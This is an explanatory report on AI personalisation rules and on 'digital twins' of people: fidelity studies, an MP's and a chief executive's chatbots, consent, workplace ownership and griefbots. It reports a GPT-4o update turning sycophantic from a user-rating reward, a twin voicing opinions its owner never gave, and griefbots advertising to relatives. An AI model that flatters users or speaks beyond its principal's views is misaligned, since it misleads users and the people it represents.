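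Root rules resemble Tier One, but OpenAI writes them and they go beyond the law. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI added a root-level section in October 2025 that discourages language likely to isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Users can't waive this protection. OpenAI also ranks itself above developers, whereas Kirk and colleagues put model providers and application providers together in Tier Two.

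The three tiers don't distinguish between what a user asks for and what a system infers about her, but this distinction is central to OpenAI's rules. OpenAI says ChatGPT's personalisation should never override anything above the guideline level. Yet its section on objectivity, one level higher, lets users customise the assistant to match their viewpoints. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) suggests how the two fit together. Tone and style can shift with context, but truthfulness and objectivity can change only if someone explicitly asks, so the change stays visible. Under this reading, ChatGPT's memory can make answers shorter or warmer without an instruction, but it can't make them more one-sided. Users can also set the assistant's base style, warmth and use of emoji.

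Models don't always follow the rules. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, although the Model Spec discouraged this. OpenAI attributed the problem partly to an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. PRISK found that sycophancy also rose sharply when GPT-5.4 received a user profile, which looks like the unrequested drift that OpenAI wants to prevent.

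Anthropic's constitution for Claude lets the model judge how to weigh a user's immediate wishes against her long-term interests, as long as it stays honest. With a ranked list of rules, she could more easily predict which requests the model would follow, but the model would have less room to respond when a request works against her own goals.

### A user who never wants to be challenged

Suppose a user tells her assistant never to challenge her political views. Tier One doesn't prevent this unless her views lead to illegal content, such as threats. In Tier Two, a company may require the assistant to present several viewpoints on contested questions. Kirk and colleagues give the example of cannabis legalisation. The user's request succeeds unless the company has such a rule. The framework leaves that decision to the company, with no guidance on what it should decide. If she dislikes the decision,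 she can switch to another company or, with enough skill and computing power, adapt an open model herself.

OpenAI's rules are more specific. They let users explicitly override objectivity, so ChatGPT should normally stop volunteering counterarguments if a user asks it to, but not merely because its memory suggests that she dislikes them.

The request is harder to apply when she gets a fact wrong. Say she believes a recent tax cut doubled government revenue, when revenue fell, and she wants help writing to a newspaper about it. Gârbacea's bounds require the assistant to correct her, because accuracy must be the same for everyone. OpenAI lets users explicitly ask for a different factual stance, so the result depends on whether a request about "political views" also covers revenue figures. It probably shouldn't, since she can reject arguments about what taxes are for and still want her numbers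 to be right. Anthropic's emphasis on honesty also supports correcting her. The newspaper's readers have an interest in the correction too, but the three tiers protect them only if the law or the company already has a suitable rule.

The tiers also don't specify how long her request should last. She might have made it during a bitter election campaign and forgotten it by the next one, when she asks which candidate's housing plan would lower her rent more. Gârbacea would let her inspect and reset her stored preferences, but that helps only if she thinks to look. The assistant could instead remind her of the request and ask whether she still wants it.

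## How closely digital twins match the people they copy

A digital twin's value depends on how closely it matches the person it copies. Companies already sell twins to market researchers as stand-ins for real respondents, and one, Simile, raised $100 million in February 2026. The largest test so far suggests that twins capture little that is specific to the person.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,784 people in the US with their digital twins across 19 new studies, on subjects such as sharing news, online privacy, luxury goods and hiring algorithms. The team, mostly at Columbia University, registered 164 outcomes and the main measures of fidelity in advance, so they couldn't choose flattering ones afterwards.

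### Building a twin from 500 answers

The participants came from an existing panel, which Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) describe in *Twin-2K-500*. The panel's 2,058 members had each spent about two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions. The questions included 14 demographic questions, 279 personality items, tests of reasoning and financial knowledge, choices about splitting money, classic experiments on biased judgement, and 40 decisions about whether to buy a product at a given price.

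Peng and colleagues built each twin from these answers by prompting GPT-4.1, without training it. The prompt contained the person's questions and answers, about 128,000 characters in all, and instructions to answer a new survey as that person, stay consistent with her earlier answers, and allow for human limitations, uncertainty and biases. The new questions followed, with blanks for the model to fill in. Where a study randomly assigned people to different versions of a question, each twin got the same version as its person.

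### Two measures of fidelity

Peng and colleagues measured individual accuracy as

accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute deviation / range)

The mean absolute deviation is the average distance between people's answers and their twins' answers, and the range is the distance between the two ends of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

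Their other measure is the correlation across people. For a single question, it shows whether people who gave higher answers have twins that did too. A correlation of 1 means the twins reproduce the differences between people perfectly, apart from any overall shift or stretch in the answers, and 0 means they carry no information about those differences.

The two measures can disagree sharply. Suppose five people rate from 1 to 7 how willing they would be to lend a relative $2,000, and two companies build twins of them:

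| Person | Own answer | Company A's twin | Company B's twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Carla | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Dev | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Eve | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| **Accuracy** | | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| **Correlation** | | Counted as 0 | 1 |

Company A's twins all give the same answer. It is right for Carla and one point off for the others, so the average error is 0.8 and the accuracy is 1 − 0.8/6 = 0.87. Yet the twins contain no information about who is more willing to lend. Company B's answers are all two points too high, so subtracting two from each would make them perfect. But random answers would score about 0.70 on average, which is better than company B. A guess near the middle of the scale gets a high accuracy score whenever most people are near the middle too.

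### What the personal data added

Peng and colleagues therefore compared the full twins with versions that had less information, and with random answers:

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Her 14 demographic answers | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about her | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

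Most of the improvement over random answers came from patterns the model had learned about how people respond in general. Personal data added only 0.014 to accuracy, and the 14 demographic answers accounted for nearly all of that. The rest of the personal data added 0.002, which could easily be chance. Per-user terms in reward models failed in much the same way.

The full data helped more with correlation, but 0.197 is still low. If answers follow a bell curve, twins with that correlation would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. (The model's correlation with no personal data is above zero because some people saw different versions of a question, which moved their answers and the model's in the same direction.)

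The twins' low correlation may be due to the personal data rather than the model, since a person's 500 answers apparently contain limited information about what she'll say on an unrelated subject. Peng and colleagues gave the same data to XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning program, and also trained it on other participants' answers to each new question. Even with 650 of those answers, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins matched the correlation of XGBoost trained on about 180 people without seeing anyone's answers to the new questions, so they could be useful when nobody has yet run the study.

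### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues also identified five systematic distortions in the twins' answers. One is insufficient individuation, meaning that twins differ from each other less than people do. This happened on 154 of the 164 outcomes. For example, almost all the twins said their fathers had only finished high school. On average, a twin's answer was closer to the one the model gave with no personal data than to the answer of the person it copied.

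When the twins' answers did differ from the model's default, they often shifted towards a stereotype. Liberals in the study supported regulating hidden fees more than conservatives did, and the twins of liberals exaggerated that support. Across all outcomes, the full twins' answers were closer to those of demographics-only twins than to the real people's.

Digital twins match some groups better than others, a problem called representation bias. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics, and moderate religious attendance. A company that used twins to plan a service would get its least reliable information about poorer customers.

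The twins also showed ideological biases, though not simply towards one political party. They expressed more trust in other people than their human counterparts did, were less opposed to employers using hiring algorithms, and saw targeted advertising as less of an intrusion on privacy.

The last distortion is hyper-rationality, in which twins are better informed or more logical than the people they copy. Toubia and colleagues showed panel members an arbitrary number, then asked them how many African countries belong to the United Nations. People's estimates shifted towards that number, but 98.8% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54. The mega-study's prompt included an instruction to allow for human limitations, but its twins were still far better informed about fees and surcharges than the people they copied.

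### What the 85% and 88% figures measure

Two earlier studies reported results that sound much better. Toubia and colleagues tested their twins on 88 questions kept out of the prompt, and the twins' accuracy was 72%. When people answered the same questions again at least two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers with 82% accuracy. Dividing 72% by 82% gives a relative accuracy of about 88%.

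This division makes sense because a twin can't be expected to match a person better than she matches herself, but it ignores how accurate random guessing would be. Random answers were 59% accurate on those questions, which becomes 72% after the same division. The twins covered only a little over half the distance between the accuracy of random answers and people's own consistency. The mega-study's twins were 74.8% accurate, slightly higher than the 72% here before the division, though on different questions. Its results look worse mainly because it added comparisons with demographics-only twins and with a model that had no personal data.

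*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested AI twins of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours about their life, work and views on society. GPT-4o was then given each transcript and answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person. The twins chose exactly the same option as their person 68.85% of the time. People repeated their own choices two weeks later 81.25% of the time, so the twins matched people's answers 85% as often as people matched their own. Twins that had only demographic data scored 71% on the same measure.

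Matching an answer exactly is harder than coming close enough for partial credit. Random guessing would score 27% on this survey, compared with 59% in Twin-2K-500. The 85% and 88% figures are not directly comparable because they are ratios of different kinds of accuracy.

Park and colleagues have since repeated the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5, leaving out 27 survey questions that resembled questions in the interview:

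| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Give everyone the commonest answer | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographic data | 60.4% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Personal data clearly helped here. Twins built from both interviews and surveys agreed with their person 73% of the time and with a model that had no personal data 64% of the time, the reverse of the pattern in the mega-study. They also reduced seven of the eight measured distortions by roughly half, all except hyper-rationality.

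### Correlation across questions or across people

Park and colleagues also reported a correlation of 0.78 for personality in the original study, much higher than the mega-study's 0.197, but the two correlations measure different things. Park and colleagues checked whether each person's twin had the same high and low scores across five personality traits. Peng and colleagues compared people with each other on one question at a time.

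The first kind of correlation can be high even if the twin captures nothing distinctive about its person. For example, most people in the Columbia panel rated themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a typical profile fits most of them fairly well. In the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5, demographics-only twins reached a correlation of 0.73 across traits, but their average error was no smaller than the error from predicting the sample's average scores for everyone. Interviews raised the correlation to 0.83.

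*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) calculated correlations both across one person's answers and across people for the same twins, using the Twin-2K-500 data and six language models. Correlations across one person's answers were medium to large. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than random. Twins' answers also tended to be too high for people who gave low answers and too low for people who gave high ones, as happens when a model pulls everyone towards the middle.

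### Familiar questions and new ones

The type of correlation can't explain everything, because the interviews also improved exact matches. A likely reason is that the interviews covered many of the same topics as the survey. Park and colleagues found that a transcript contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For example, if a man mentions that he is a full-time student, a model can infer that he probably has no supervisor at work. Nothing in the Columbia questionnaire would help as much in predicting whether someone would share a news story about pink bananas.

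In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) provide stronger evidence that this matters. They built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households for four decades and wasn't designed for making twins. On 183 questions kept out of the prompts, the best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation across people was 0.590. With that correlation, twins would put two people in the right order about 70% of the time. But the test questions came from the same panel as the personal data, and answers about someone's job, family and household are often closely related, so we can't safely expect a correlation of 0.590 on a new subject.

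Their experiment also compared ways of building a twin. More information helped, but when it was ranked by how much people's answers varied, the last quarter added little. A raw record of a person's past answers gave better accuracy than a written summary. Letting the model reason before it answered improved correlation but not accuracy.

Another concern is leakage, where the model has already seen a survey or experiment in its training data. Peng and colleagues found signs of this when they tested the default effect, people's tendency to keep whatever option is preselected. Twins showed a strong default effect on organ donation, the subject of a famous 2003 paper, but the human participants showed none. In a less familiar test about green energy, only the human participants showed the effect. In the organ donation test, the twins seem to have reproduced the published finding instead of predicting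 how these participants would respond.

Leakage explains the interview results less completely. Park and colleagues never released the transcripts or made individual answers openly available, so GPT-4o is very unlikely to have memorised them. It could have learned which attitudes tend to go together from decades of published survey results, but twins given only demographics had the same advantage and barely beat guessing the most common answer. Still, that background knowledge may make an interview more useful for predicting answers to this survey than for predicting views on a subject with little data.

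### Whether newer models do better

Twins have improved only a little since these studies began, even though language models have become much better. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on the panel's data. The best result came from ordinary GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its answers set to zero, which raised the correlation to 0.232.

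On the Twin-2K-500 tasks, Zhang and Ma's six models had accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0%, about the same as the original twins. The newest DeepSeek model, V4-Flash, was better at imitating human errors, reproducing 11 of 16 classic effects, while the other five models reproduced five to seven.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) examines how Democrats and Republicans view each other, a subject on which personal data ought to help. After removing differences between the parties, the average correlation across people was 0.190 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.222 for GPT-5.4. The correlation rose from 0.017 to 0.111 between two Llama models and fell slightly between two Qwen models.

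The most current comparison uses Claude Opus 5.5, which matched 69.4% of answers with interviews alone. That is close to the 68.85% that Park and colleagues first reported for GPT-4o, although removing the overlapping questions may have made the later test harder. A much smaller Qwen model did better, reaching 75.2% after training on other participants' answers to the same questions. Getting that improvement requires surveying many people first, an expense that twins are supposed to avoid.

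### Twins as research subjects

For many studies, researchers need only an average, such as whether one message persuades more people than another. Twins sometimes get the average right without predicting individuals' answers. In one experiment from Twin-2K-500, people took more risks when a choice was described in terms of losses instead of gains. Wang and colleagues calculated that the effect was 0.76 standard deviations among people and 0.94 among twins. But among participants who saw the same description, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was 0.003.

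That correlation limits how many human participants the twins can replace. Researchers can survey some people, use their answers to correct the twins' errors, and then add predictions from twins of people they haven't surveyed. If the correlation is ρ, this can reduce the variance of an estimate (a measure of its uncertainty) by at most about ρ². Across 12 experiments, the median correlation was 0.028, which allows a reduction of less than 0.1%. The highest was 0.260, which allows 6.7%. Making up for a 10% shortfall in planned participants would require a correlation of about 0.32.

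Without human answers to correct them, the twins' averages can be badly wrong. One question in Twin-2K-500 described a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of their twins. A health agency that relied on the twins would be unprepared for most of the refusals. People may not catch such mistakes. Peng and colleagues asked 68 scholars, managers and students to predict the results of five experiments, and their predictions were less accurate for twins than for people.

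Twins built for market research have similar problems. For *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, Wang and Siu (2026) interviewed office workers about their work, built a twin of each, and asked the workers and their twins to evaluate ideas for new AI products. The twins' answers had a realistic overall spread, but individual twins failed to match the people they copied. A company might use such twins to screen early ideas, but not to find out which customers would buy the product.

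### A twin that negotiates or decides

A twin that acts for someone has a harder task than one that fills in a survey, because a realistic average doesn't help a person it doesn't describe. The closest evidence comes from five games that Park and colleagues' participants played for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.28 for twins built from two-hour interviews, 0.27 for twins built only from demographics, and 0.28 for a method that predicted the average choice for everyone. People's own choices two weeks later differed by only 0.21, so they were stable enough to be predicted more accurately than the interview-based twins managed.

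In one of these games, a player decides how much money to send to a stranger. The amount triples on the way, and the stranger chooses how much to return. People sent 68% of their money on average. Twins given both interviews and survey answers sent 52%, while Claude Opus 5.5 sent 50% when it had no information about anyone. A twin that bargains over money may therefore follow its model's default behavior more than its owner's habits. In another game, the prisoner's dilemma, personal data did bring the overall rate of cooperation closer to people's.

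Suppose the woman from the earlier examples lets a twin answer her brother's next loan request. The twin might offer a sensible compromise that she would never have suggested, and her brother would take it as her decision. If thousands of people used twins built on the same model, the twins would tend to err in the same direction. A lender or employer could test that model privately, learn what it usually accepts, and make every twin a slightly worse offer.

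The high fidelity figures don't cover this kind of use either. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of personalities, points out that the 85% came from comparing recorded answers. The comparison didn't involve live conversation, judges who knew the person well, or changes over a long period. (Whether an audience finds an imitation authentic is a separate matter, since it may never have heard the person's real view.) Changes over time could be a particular problem. When Zhang and Ma built twins from data collected during the COVID-19 pandemic, giving the models the date and recent events did little to improve their predictions.

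The woman's own answers may also change, since people in Park and colleagues' study changed about a fifth of their survey answers within two weeks. But a twin with authority to act may agree to a loan before she can change her mind. It would be safer for the twin to draft a reply and wait for her approval. If she wants a good deal, she may be better off with an assistant that follows her explicit instructions, such as a limit of $500 and repayment by June. Peng and colleagues likewise suggest that twins may be more promising as well-informed advisers than as exact copies.

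## Twins people make of themselves: a British MP and a chief executive

People are already using digital twins of themselves at work, although the evidence on the twins' fidelity is weak. In August 2025 Mark Sewards, the Labour MP for Leeds South West and Morley, launched a chatbot that answered his constituents in his own voice. Jeremy Allaire, who runs the stablecoin company Circle (stablecoins are cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value), has given more than 1,000 employees access to a chatbot that writes like him. Both men chose to copy themselves, so neither was impersonated without consent, but they still had to decide what a machine could say on their behalf and to whom.

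### How Sewards built AI Mark

The suggestion came from Jeremy Smith, the head of Neural Voice, an AI start-up in the constituency. Sewards writes in *What ‘AI Mark’ taught me about the realities of the new technology* that he agreed partly to support a local business. He wanted "a clever voicemail" that could answer questions about policy and casework (constituents' individual problems, such as housing) while his office was closed.

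AI Mark ran on GPT-4o mini, which was given Sewards's stances, speeches and usual answers to casework questions. Other software turned callers' speech into text and the model's answers into speech. Sewards spent about two hours recording his voice while Smith asked questions meant to bring out a range of emotions. Sewards still found the copy too posh and too direct at times, and some callers thought it sounded angry when it couldn't answer them.

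Sewards tested AI Mark extensively, then gave it to journalists first because he expected them to try to break it. PoliticsHome's *I Spoke To Britain's First AI MP And It Got A Bit Weird* (2025) describes an hour-long conversation with it on launch day. AI Mark mostly repeated Labour's positions. It refused to write a speech for Parliament or insult other politicians, but it wrote a dating profile for Sewards, who is married with two small children.

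Its answer about the Iraq war was more serious. AI Mark told the reporter that Tony Blair's decision to go to war had divided the Labour Party and damaged public trust. Sewards, who had never spoken publicly about Iraq, said the chatbot was drawing on his policy positions and other answers he had given it. The opinion is mild, and many Labour MPs would share it, but callers could hear it in Sewards's voice before he had decided whether to say it.

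### Useful answers and risky answers

Sewards found that AI Mark needed loose limits to have worthwhile conversations, but loosening them even slightly made it more likely to produce dating profiles on demand. Some people spent hours trying to break it. One person from Ukraine had long conversations with it, hoping it would endorse a repressive regime, but it never did. After thousands of conversations, Sewards tightened the limits until AI Mark responded only to key phrases or sentences. He concedes that this made AI Mark harder to distinguish from an ordinary chatbot.

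The trade-off is hard to avoid. Where Sewards has already taken a position, AI Mark can repeat it, but so could a page on his website. A language model adds most when nobody has prepared an answer, but then its answer is a guess and, as with the survey twins, may reflect the model more than the person. The Iraq answer is a fair summary of what people commonly write about the war, but it was attributed to an MP who had said nothing about it.

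Mistakes matter more in casework. Suppose a tenant asks AI Mark whether she can stop paying rent until her landlord repairs a leak. Advice that is right for most tenants could get her evicted if her contract is unusual, and she would have some reason to think it came from her MP. Sewards told PoliticsHome that the chatbot would never be able to handle complex cases, which was why it also took messages.

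Sewards read every transcript to make sure his office didn't miss a constituent's question, so AI Mark saved him no time. Reading transcripts also let him correct mistakes, but only after the caller had heard them. If he approved each answer in advance, callers would wait for a reply, much as they do with email. Some constituents got answers about potholes, street lighting and housing, and he still thinks the technology could one day work alongside a casework team.

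### A chief executive who can talk to everyone

Allaire's twin started as an assistant that helped him compose drafts. According to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), he built it with Claude from his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications. He was impressed enough to let his employees talk to it. He can't edit its replies in a live conversation before employees read them, as he could with drafts.

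Allaire says that staff can consult the twin before bringing something to him, and that it is open to anyone "who wants to have a dialogue with me". That last phrase makes it unclear how staff should treat the twin's answers. Suppose a manager asks whether Allaire would support closing a product that few customers use, and the twin says yes. She could take this as a prediction, as advice or as permission. A constituent can ignore what AI Mark says, but the manager works for Allaire, so it would be natural for her to act on the answer. If the closure went badly, Allaire could truthfully say that he had never approved it.

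Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026) argue in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* that the word "twin" encourages misplaced trust. A company could reduce the problem with a rule that nothing the chatbot writes counts as a decision. Employees could still use it to rehearse, because a manager who wants to know what objections Allaire might raise loses little if the twin invents one Allaire wouldn't have thought of.

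Correcting the twin is harder. Only Allaire, or someone he trusts to speak for him, can say whether an answer reflects his view. The employees who ask the questions can't, because they don't already know the answers. The twin of Lenny Rachitsky, a podcast host who writes about product management, has about 100 conversations a day. If each transcript took three minutes to read, he would need five hours a day to do what Sewards did. A chief executive could instead check a sample, or only the answers on sensitive subjects, but some mistakes would get through.

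A twin can also keep the boss from hearing employees' questions. If 40 employees ask about the same rumour and all get a soothing reply, the chief executive may never learn that the rumour exists. AI Mark avoided this because recordings of its conversations went to Sewards's office. A summary of staff questions would help a company in the same way, but it would also change what staff are willing to ask. An employee who wants to know how Allaire would react to a complaint about her manager needs to know beforehand whether Allaire himself will see the question.

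Some people would rather meet the person than an AI double. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, tried offering his double for student meetings. "They actually want to meet me," he told The Straits Times.

### What consent has to cover

Sewards agreed to a system that would talk about policy and casework, and on its first day it was writing dating profiles. Agreeing in general to have a twin therefore decides very little about how it will be used. People need to know what their twin is for, who can talk to it and which subjects it must avoid. They also need a way to see what it has said, and to change the twin when they change their minds.

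Updating a twin matters partly because people can also become more like their twins. In *Social Media Clones*, Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 social media users about AI clones that would post, reply or chat for them. Some participants talked to working GPT-4 clones of their friends, and those friends then reviewed the conversations. The interviews suggested that people tend to behave more like their clones to avoid awkward mismatches. Most of the designs were imaginary, so this is only a hint about behaviour, but a politician could plausibly do the same. If a constituent quotes AI Mark on Iraq, it is less embarrassing for Sewards to adopt his chatbot's opinion than to disown the chatbot.

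Withdrawal has to cover the trained system as well as the files. If a twin looks things up in stored documents, deleting them removes most of its information about the person. But if a company has adjusted a model's weights on the person's writing, the effects of that training remain after the documents are deleted. Similarly, a synthetic voice can still be used to read out any sentence after the source recordings are deleted.

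Delphi and Personal AI differ a good deal in their terms on payment and ownership. Delphi sells chatbots that imitate their owners in text and voice. Personal AI builds a "Persona" from a user's messages, recordings and other files. The table draws on Delphi's help pages, including Nayar's *Data Security & Ownership*, and on Personal AI's *Terms of Service* (2025). Because help pages aren't a contract, what Delphi tells its customers there may be more generous than what it owes them.

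| What the person agrees to | Delphi | Personal AI |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Owner chooses, from coaching to adverts in her voice | The user's own non-commercial use |
| Audiences | Owner decides who can use it | Other customers get access only with the user's permission |
| Topics | Owner can adjust its responses | No guarantee that it will avoid sensitive topics |
| Review of output | Logs show who used it and when | The company has no duty to review anything |
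| Updating | Owner can edit it at any time | User can add or delete material |
| Withdrawal and deletion | Owner can delete the twin and all her data | User can delete material, but copies may remain |
| Payment | Owner can charge for messages, calls or membership | User may not sell the output |
| Ownership | Owner keeps what she uploads | User owns the material and output; the company owns the models |

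According to Delphi's *Digital Identity Protection* (2024), new users must also prove who they are by sending a photograph of themselves holding their identity card, and staff check each photograph by hand. A user can make a twin of someone else only with that person's clear permission.

Personal AI's terms give the user rights over what goes into the system and what comes out, but not over the model itself. They also forbid using either to train another AI model. Read literally, this ban would stop a user from using her own emails to build a second twin with a rival company, although she owns the emails under other parts of the terms.

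### People who are in the data but never agreed

People's messages contain private information about others. If the woman from the earlier examples builds a twin from her texts, it will have details of her brother's money troubles, and he may not find out until it mentions them to a cousin.

Sewards describes the casework material as his "typical solutions". Neural Voice says it used recordings from Parliament, social media profiles and previous correspondence with constituents, according to Min in *A British politician turned himself into an AI chatbot*. People who write to their MP about evictions, debts and family disputes expect his staff to read their letters, but they don't expect the letters to help train a public chatbot. A template reply on housing repairs carries little risk, but a real exchange of letters might contain an address or a diagnosis that a persistent caller could extract.

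Allaire's twin poses the same problem inside a company. It was built from his internal communications, which probably include messages meant for only three or four colleagues, perhaps about a planned redundancy, and it now answers everyone.

Personal AI's terms make users responsible for notifying other people and obtaining their consent where the law requires it. They also bar users from uploading health or financial information. But the terms list Gmail as a possible source, and few users will contact everyone who has emailed them in the past ten years or remove every mention of an illness. It would be more realistic to use only the user's side of each conversation, with names removed, though readers could often still infer from a reply what the other person wrote.

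### When the job ends

An employee's twin may stay in use after the employee leaves, a problem that Allaire, as the boss, can mostly ignore. The Straits Times mentions a start-up, Sensay, that plans to sell companies AI versions of departing employees to serve as a sort of consultant. The law firm Gowling WLG asks whether an employer can keep using such a twin, training it on old data and sending it to meet clients. It advises companies to settle this in the contract beforehand.

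Many existing contracts favour the employer. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Once It Has Been Trained, Who Will Own My Digital Twin* (2024), the librarian Lisa Hinchliffe treats ownership as already settled at the University of Illinois. The university's rules give it all intellectual property that employees develop in their work, except copyright in traditional academic works such as course notes and scholarly publications. A professor there could therefore own her lectures while the university owned the chatbot that delivered them.

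Eightfold's *Digital Twin Standalone Product Terms* (2025) provide that, as between Eightfold and the business that bought its software, the business owns whatever the twin produces. The terms cover hosting, backups and support but not an employee's consent or what happens when she leaves.

Skellett, an employer quoted in MPA's *Digital twins are coming. Is HR ready?*, takes the opposite view. He says the twin belongs to the individual, and that a company that used to rent the person could keep renting the digital version. Another contributor suggests royalties. This seems fairer than outright ownership by the employer, at least for a twin that uses someone's name and manner. A search tool for the same person's old project notes is different, because the company has a good claim to keep those notes.

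The other difficulty is that employees who depend on their salary may not feel able to refuse. Mondaq's *AI Digital Twins in the Workplace* warns British employers that compelling people to take part without a legal basis could lead to grievances and claims of forced resignation. It also questions whether staff would reasonably expect information from their everyday work to be used in a twin. SHRM's *Protecting Digital Personas* reports advice that a line in the staff handbook usually isn't enough to waive significant rights, and that companies would probably need a separate, voluntary agreement with employees.

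### A test for permissible twins

In 2024 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed a general test for "digital duplicates", which they call the minimally viable permissibility principle. By "minimally viable" they mean that people with very different moral views should be able to accept it. Creating and using a twin is permissible if it meets five conditions:

- The person it copies has given informed consent to its creation and continuing use.
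- It has at least some positive value.
- People who deal with it know that it is a duplicate.
- Somebody takes appropriate steps to reduce the risks.
- The situation doesn't call for the real person.

Under this test, the person must know who is copying her and why, and should be able to try the twin and veto it before anyone else uses it. She can withdraw consent at any time, and a change in the twin's form or use requires fresh consent. Sewards easily met this standard, and Allaire seems to have done so too. Allaire himself decided to turn his private drafting aid into a company-wide adviser, a change that requires fresh consent. If a company did the same with an employee's twin, it would have to ask her again.

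Both twins also have enough value to pass, since Danaher and Nyholm require very little. Both are open about being artificial. AI Mark's name says that it is an AI, and it reminded the reporter of this when she asked for Sewards's personal opinions. The condition requires only this openness, but Allaire's staff also need to know whether an answer binds him and who will read their questions.

Danaher and Nyholm expect risk reduction to be the hardest condition to meet, partly because digital copies are easy to spread and hard to destroy. AI Mark probably failed this condition on launch day and met it later, after Sewards tightened its limits and read the transcripts, but by then it was much less useful. Allaire's twin may or may not meet it, depending on arrangements inside Circle, chiefly who corrects its answers and what it can repeat from his internal messages.

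Reporting a broken street light doesn't require a real MP, but a constituent in distress might need one. AI Mark was willing to listen to such callers and direct them to mental health services, which is better than no answer but no substitute for someone who can act. At Circle, an employee who wants to report misconduct or contest her dismissal should reach a real person. Danaher and Nyholm accept that expectations about when a real person is needed vary between cultures and may change as people get used to twins.

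The five conditions are meant to be sufficient, so a twin that fails one isn't necessarily wrong, though even a twin that meets them all may be a bad idea. The larger weakness is that they require consent only from the person copied. Constituents whose letters went into AI Mark, or colleagues whose emails went into Allaire's twin, are treated only as a risk to manage. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* proposes backing the principle with enforceable legal rights and technical control over the data. That would help most with withdrawing consent, which otherwise depends on a company's willingness to switch the system off.

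### Twins of the dead

When someone dies, the only person who could correct their twin or withdraw consent is gone. Danaher and Nyholm would normally require the person to have given permission while alive. Without it, they suggest that nobody should make a twin for some period after the death, with possible exceptions such as research on public figures. They mention copyright protection, which lasts about 70 years, as a rough guide to how long that period should be.

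*Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) examines the problem using three invented products. It distinguishes the data donor, whose data the twin uses; the data recipient, who holds that data after the donor's death; and the service interactant, who talks to the twin. One person can be both recipient and interactant, as in the paper's first story.

Bianca uploads her late grandmother Laura's messages to an app called MaNana, which creates a chatbot that impresses her by imitating Laura, down to the typing errors. One evening, after her free premium trial has ended, she is making carbonara from Laura's recipe when the chatbot advises her to order it from a delivery service instead. Bianca feels that she has disrespected her grandmother and wants to say goodbye, but the app lets her delete only her own account, not the chatbot.

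A 70-year wait would have prevented this, but Bianca was 28 when Laura died and would have had to wait until she was 98. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska think a ban on recreating relatives is unworkable, partly because companies would struggle to verify a dead person's consent. They suggest that the app instead ask the user questions, such as whether she had ever talked with her grandmother about how her grandmother wanted to be remembered. This is a weak safeguard because a determined user can click through the questions. A ban on advertising in a dead person's voice would be easier to enforce and would have addressed what upset Bianca.

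In the second story, a dying mother trains a chatbot of herself for her eight-year-old son. She and the boy's father have both consented. After her death the chatbot tells the boy that she will always be there for him, and later begins to describe meeting him in person. A warning label is little use to a child who isn't sure what death is, so Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would restrict these services to adults.

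In the third story, Henry secretly makes a twin of himself while in palliative care and prepays for 20 years. After the funeral, his two adult children get an email inviting them to talk to it. His son ignores the invitation and receives a stream of reminders, some of them written by the twin. His daughter finds the twin comforting at first and then exhausting. When she asks the company to switch it off, the company refuses because its contract was with Henry. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska conclude that companies should need the donor's consent to create a twin and the relatives' consent before it contacts them. They also want companies to offer a respectful way of retiring a twin, and to retire it automatically after a long period without use.

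Real services can have the opposite problem and end while the family still wants them. HereAfter recorded people's life stories so that relatives could ask questions and hear the answers in the person's own voice. The company has since announced that it is shutting down. Account holders can keep the recordings if they request them by email, but they will lose the service that answered their questions. Personal AI's terms also let the company discontinue its service at any time without notice, so a promise of 20 years would depend on the business behind it.

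The law has been slow to fill these gaps. News Arena India's *The AI afterlife* (2026) explains that Australians, unlike Americans, have no general right to control the use of their voice or likeness. Copyright probably protects the recordings a person makes for her twin but not what the twin says afterwards, and much therefore depends on the company's terms. Polskie Radio reported that Hollanek, speaking to a Polish news agency, still called the industry largely unregulated.

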